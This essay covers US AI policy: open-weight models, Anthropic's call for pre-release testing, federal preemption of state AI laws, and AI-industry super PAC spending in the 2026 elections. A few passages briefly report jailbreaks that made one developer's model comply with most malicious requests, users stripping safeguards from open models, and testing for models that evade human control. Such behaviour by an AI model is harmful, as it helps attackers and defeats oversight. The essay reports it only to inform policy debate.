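The first version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* had 25 signatories, including a16z, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that coverage quickly focused on their absence, and that OpenAI and Google signed a few days later. PPC Land counted 77 signatories, including those two, and a later copy lists about 270, among them Amazon and EleutherAI. Anthropic is on none of these lists. Signing late and under public pressure doesn't prove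 much enthusiasm, but it makes it harder to claim that all the leading closed developers openly want open models gone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a July 27 post that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

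He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against industrial-scale distillation. He called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment is the problem of making a model pursue what its developers intend.) He wanted the tests to determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

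Masnick objected that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good, and noted that it had never released one. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the matter. But the chip and distillation measures target Chinese developers whether or not they publish weights, and a test that open models could pass isn't a ban. The stronger objection is that if failing the test blocked a release, Amodei's proposal would amount to licensing the most capable models, and open ones would fail more often because testers would have to assume that users could remove the safeguards.

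The administration publicly settled on a narrower complaint. Axios reported that it endorsed open weights and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation that amounted to theft. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's.

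### What the evidence shows about open models

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the leading closed ones by about three months on average, on an index combining many benchmarks. Amodei likewise thought distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

Open models may lag further behind in dangerous abilities than in overall performance. The British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and found them significantly below those of other frontier models. A developer can distil much of another model's general competence without matching it at everything. So a regulator that judged open models by their overall scores could overestimate their danger. It also could not infer a model's abilities in biology from a hacking test alone.

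Safeguards on open models are generally weak. PPC Land notes that Amodei's post quoted the AI Security Institute's warning that users can remove them and share copies that nobody can monitor. Some safeguards often fail even when nobody has removed them. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The gap reflects the developers' care more than openness, since a jailbreak needs no access to the weights.

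A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, with no visible loss of other abilities, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method also seems less suited to preventing hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of the skill an attacker wants.

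Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack. The signatories have a fair case in cybersecurity. Companies can often fix a flaw in their software within days of finding it, and two large security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, signed the letter. But if open models lag behind closed ones at hacking, that lag also helps defenders with early access to closed models.

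Defence is harder in biology. Amodei argued that a sufficiently capable model might help somebody make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the introduction of Covid-19 vaccines, to show how much work a defence takes. Even if every laboratory had the same model, vaccines would still need trials, factories and distribution. This is the strongest reason to test open models before release, though it applies only to models that would give an attacker substantial help.

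### Chinese developers and a unilateral licence

An American licensing agency would have little power over Moonshot, which can publish its weights from China. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host unlicensed models, and agencies could refuse to buy products built on them. Law-abiding companies would comply, but a criminal could still download the weights, as Amodei's argument against a ban implies. He conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and include even the Chinese Communist Party.

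The security benefit of refusing an American open release would therefore last until a Chinese developer published an equally capable model. That might be a few months, or longer for hacking if the Kimi K3 result is typical. A few months could help people repairing software a great deal, but would do little against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for.

If American regulators refused or discouraged open releases, more developers could also turn to Chinese models. These are already the world's default choice for open weights, according to *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute brief by Gupta, Fuller and Speer. The brief cites tests that found them much easier than American models to jailbreak or hijack, and reports that several write less secure code depending on who the user is.

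### Safe harbours and staged releases

Leading American labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's remedy, proposed by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, would grant this protection only to labs that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The three expect competition among the companies hosting these models to push prices towards the cost of computing.

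A lab could decline the bargain, so a16z's objections apply less to the bargain than to a licence. But the labs keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, which would be harder to police if they published the weights. Anthropic says it often can't identify the accounts responsible until they have extracted a great deal, and a lab that published its weights would have no accounts to watch. Startups would also gain little from antitrust protection, since they have few dealings with rivals that a court would object to.

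A licensing law could instead approve a model in stages, first for hosted use and later for publication. Several months of monitored use would show what people tried to do with the model and give defenders time to prepare before the weights were released. This would suit a company like OpenAI, which already runs a hosting business, but a university group without one would have to find a partner to run its model before it could publish the weights.

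## Federal preemption and the money spent on elections

Any of the 50 states could pass its own licensing law, so opponents who defeated licensing in Congress might have to fight it again in states such as California or New York. That is one reason a16z and Meta have backed preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The other is cost, since companies must repeat some of their compliance work when state laws differ.

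Congress could forbid states to license AI models and then create a federal licence, which would leave a16z worse off than it is now. The firm therefore needs a federal law that both preempts state laws and regulates AI lightly.

### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem describes three ways federal law can override state law. Congress can expressly forbid states from passing certain laws. A state law can also be invalid because nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or because it would defeat the federal law's purpose. Federal rules can also cover a subject so completely that states have no room to add their own.

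Kedem adds that Congress can bar states from regulating something without regulating it itself. For example, it could void state transparency laws without passing a federal one. He advises Congress to state its intent clearly, though, because of the legal presumption that states may govern themselves. Congress can't order states to pass laws or make their officials enforce federal ones.

As with licences, the argument about cost rests on small companies. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) wrote that some startups don't have even one full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers off the product to comply with a new state law. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, he recalled warning one of the firm's portfolio companies about a state bill that it hadn't known about and that would essentially have put it out of business. He put the number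 of state AI bills in the 2026 sessions at roughly 1,500, after about 200 became law the year before.

Those numbers cover every kind of AI law, and the laws that regulate frontier models mostly spare startups. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies above the same $500 million revenue threshold that New York's RAISE Act uses. A typical startup is more likely to struggle with state rules about chatbots or automated hiring. Those rules govern how AI is used, which a16z would mostly leave to the states, so the preemption it asks for would do little about them. It would help small developers with a few laws, such as California's AB 2013, which makes developers of any size summarise their training data.

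One large state can also set rules for the whole country. Few companies would train a separate model for each state, so most would follow the strictest rule in any market they couldn't give up. a16z quotes a Biden administration complaint that California's pork rules would force the industry to conform to "whatever State (with market power) is the greatest outlier". If California required a licence for AI models, developers would likewise have to delay release everywhere until the state approved the model, or keep it out of the country's most populous state.

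Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, and Andreessen Horowitz wants judges to have better data for that comparison. But the Supreme Court upheld California's pork law in 2023, which gives the firm good reason to prefer an act of Congress.

### a16z's division of powers

Perault's 2025 essay proposed that the federal government should make any rules about the design, construction and performance of models. The states would enforce their laws on crime, consumer protection, civil rights and competition when somebody used AI to break them. This follows the principle "regulate use, not development" by leaving use to the states and development to Congress, which a16z hopes will do little to regulate it.

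Andreessen Horowitz's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in December 2025, describes in nine parts what Congress should do. Four cover infrastructure, research, worker training and modernising government. The other five would punish harmful uses, protect children, prepare for catastrophic security risks, set a national transparency standard and divide powers between Washington and the states.

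On catastrophic risk, the roadmap suggests a federal office to test whether models can help with biological or nuclear attacks, or can evade human control, but gives it no power to stop a release. Under the transparency standard, the developer of a powerful base model would disclose who built it, when it came out, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, its languages and its terms of service. These disclosures would not show whether the model had failed a safety test.

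Perault also uses the word "licensing" more broadly than most people, as he acknowledges, and his definition rules out many compromises. If the government required frontier models to reach a certain score on its benchmark before release, a16z would reasonably call that licensing. But he says the firm also considers voluntary certification "a form of licensing" if it gives a company some protection from lawsuits, because startups might find it harder to qualify.

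Critics reply that preemption without a real federal standard would leave a gap. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said in 2025 that Congress couldn't block state protections until it had passed its own on children's safety and privacy, eWeek reported. By March 2026 this view was close to a consensus, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), but people still disagreed about what the national framework should contain. a16z's roadmap would technically fill the gap, but if it replaced the safety frameworks and incident reports that California and New York require, the public would know less about dangerous models than it does now.

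### From the moratorium to the Senate draft

The first serious attempt at preemption included no federal standard. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax bill. It was a top priority for Meta, Microsoft and a16z, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, and Andreessen personally argued for it. AppleInsider reported that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft lobbied for it through a trade group, Incompas, and declined to comment.

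The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars (Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025)). Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Blackburn agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting, according to Inside Privacy. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep the moratorium once the deal had failed.

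Collin McCune, a16z's chief lobbyist, still thinks the moratorium was "the right thing to do" and that people misunderstood it. States could have kept enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud, when someone used AI to break them. But Perault concedes that the firm's own position would also let states pass laws specifically against AI fraud. The moratorium a16z supported would therefore have banned some laws that the firm's position allows.

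Congressional leaders tried again that November through the annual defence bill and failed, as Jones (2026), in *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations*, recounts for the Future of Life Institute. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relied on indirect pressure:

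- The Attorney General had to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and deny those states part of their federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The president's advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress, which could not override state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, or a state's own use of AI.

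a16z published its roadmap the following Wednesday. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* noted that the firm had broken with the idea of exclusive national oversight. Even so, it had plenty of influence over the administration. White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly called a16z before any other outsider when they considered moves on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

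The administration's recommendations to Congress, released on March 20, 2026, would bar states from regulating AI development, restricting the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, and holding developers liable when other people misuse their models. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described these categories as broad and raised the question of whether the second would cover AI decisions about jobs and healthcare. It also suggested that the administration wanted Congress to keep states out of these areas and then leave them unregulated.

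Perault welcomed the recommendations because they focused on development. But the second category goes further than a16z's stated principle, because a state might reasonably want to restrict something that is harmless when one person does it but not when a machine does it to thousands of people at once. The third would have helped Meta and other publishers of open weights by stopping states from adopting the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which makes publishers pay for harm done with modified copies.

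On June 4, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a more balanced proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on use or deployment. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

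Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal standards a maximum rather than a minimum. A state that discovered a new danger in 2027 would have had to wait for Congress to act or for the freeze to end. a16z could welcome the division between development and use, but that spring it had objected to mandatory safety frameworks as a burden on startups. The draft's threshold would have exempted nearly all startups from them.

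In September the Senate negotiators went further on both preemption and federal control, with a draft that would have overridden state AI laws and let the government block certain models, according to Stan, who cited a Reuters story based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. A company could have challenged a block in federal court. The negotiators were Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and they still disagreed over who should run the safety tests. For a16z, the draft would have meant accepting something close to a licence in return for preemption. Meta's view of the proposals after the moratorium is less clear than a16z's. The new bills in December were worse for both companies because they included a power to block models but did not preempt stronger state laws.

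### Leading the Future, Meta and Public First

In August 2025, during the debate in Congress, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, an organisation meant to influence who was elected to Congress. They said it had $100 million. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) lists the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the search company Perplexity among the other backers. The network combines non-profit groups with super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Its affiliates include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

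Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against hostile ones. Leading the Future says it will oppose candidates who don't support AI's growth, and it warns that China could dominate the technology. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws, so its donors are paying for preemption at least as much as for opposition to licensing.

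Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The launch figure seems to have included money not yet received. Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.1 million by the end of March 2026, according to Americans for Financial Reform. By late June, the total had passed $100 million and the network had entered nearly 30 races, Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

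Meta runs its own super PACs, separate from Leading the Future. It announced one for California on August 26, 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a New York Times figure that Meta had set aside $65 million for state races in 2026. This spending could help Meta even if preemption failed, because states would keep writing AI laws and Meta would have helped elect some of the people writing them.

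Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months after Leading the Future. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Anthropic stipulated that the non-profit couldn't spend the money on elections, though such a gift can free other money for campaigning. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Carson speaks for Public First as well as for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they associated with the AI industry. Teachers' unions and AI workers helped fund Guardrails Alliance.

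### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. His defeat could have discouraged other state legislators from writing AI laws.

By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest figure, perhaps because it includes allied groups. By any of these counts, the side that wanted more regulation also spent heavily, and it probably outspent Leading the Future.

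Bores came second in the Democratic primary on June 23. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and had rebuffed both networks. Leading the Future kept a prominent opponent out of Congress but didn't gain an ally. The voters hadn't rejected licensing either, since the RAISE Act doesn't require it.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, about 42% of it on this race. Afterwards they became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending in the general election had gone to contested races. That month Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

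### The November results

Published totals for the whole election vary widely because they count different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the largest total, most of which is cryptocurrency money.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Gage | AI-focused super PACs, from federal filings as of November 6 |
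| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats, from White's tracker |
| $250 million | White | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together |

White puts cryptocurrency spending at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to Stan's figure. None of the three AI totals includes Meta's spending on state races. Gage divides her $72.3 million into $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. Those groups therefore outspent a16z's side on federal candidates, with considerable help from one AI company's staff and money.

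Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. That balance and Gage's $27.9 million together make up roughly half of the money it had raised. Federal candidate totals exclude running costs, state races and issue advertising, which may account for much of the rest.

In the general election the network spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The Republicans the network backed in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Gage says the network lost every competitive race it entered, but she also credits it with the victory of Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who beat a candidate backed by Public First.

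Leading the Future responded that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who really cared. Many of its candidates had won, but White explains that such a record means little because a super PAC can raise its success rate by giving modest support to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake advertised a rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

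Public First also had mixed results. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Of the 13 general-election candidates Gage names as backed by one network or the other, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. A candidate's party would therefore have predicted almost every result, and knowing which AI network backed the candidate would have added very little.

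Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, in large part because of other issues. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war with Iran for the Republican losses, according to Tazelaar (2026), in *The Year of the Veteran*, published by a group that supports Democratic veterans. The same swing makes it hard to judge Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. All 11 of their targets lost, but nearly all of them were Republicans.

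In an NBC exit poll, 56% of respondents said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and local voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But someone who objects to a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion on whether a federal office should approve models. Primaries remove the effect of party, but in the most expensive one, both leading candidates favoured AI safety.

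The results may matter more for their effect on politicians' fears. White argues that these super PACs get much of their leverage from lawmakers who worry about becoming the next target. A member of Congress who watched Leading the Future lose in South Carolina has less reason to worry about voting for a licence. But Bores did lose, and the network still has $20 million to spend.
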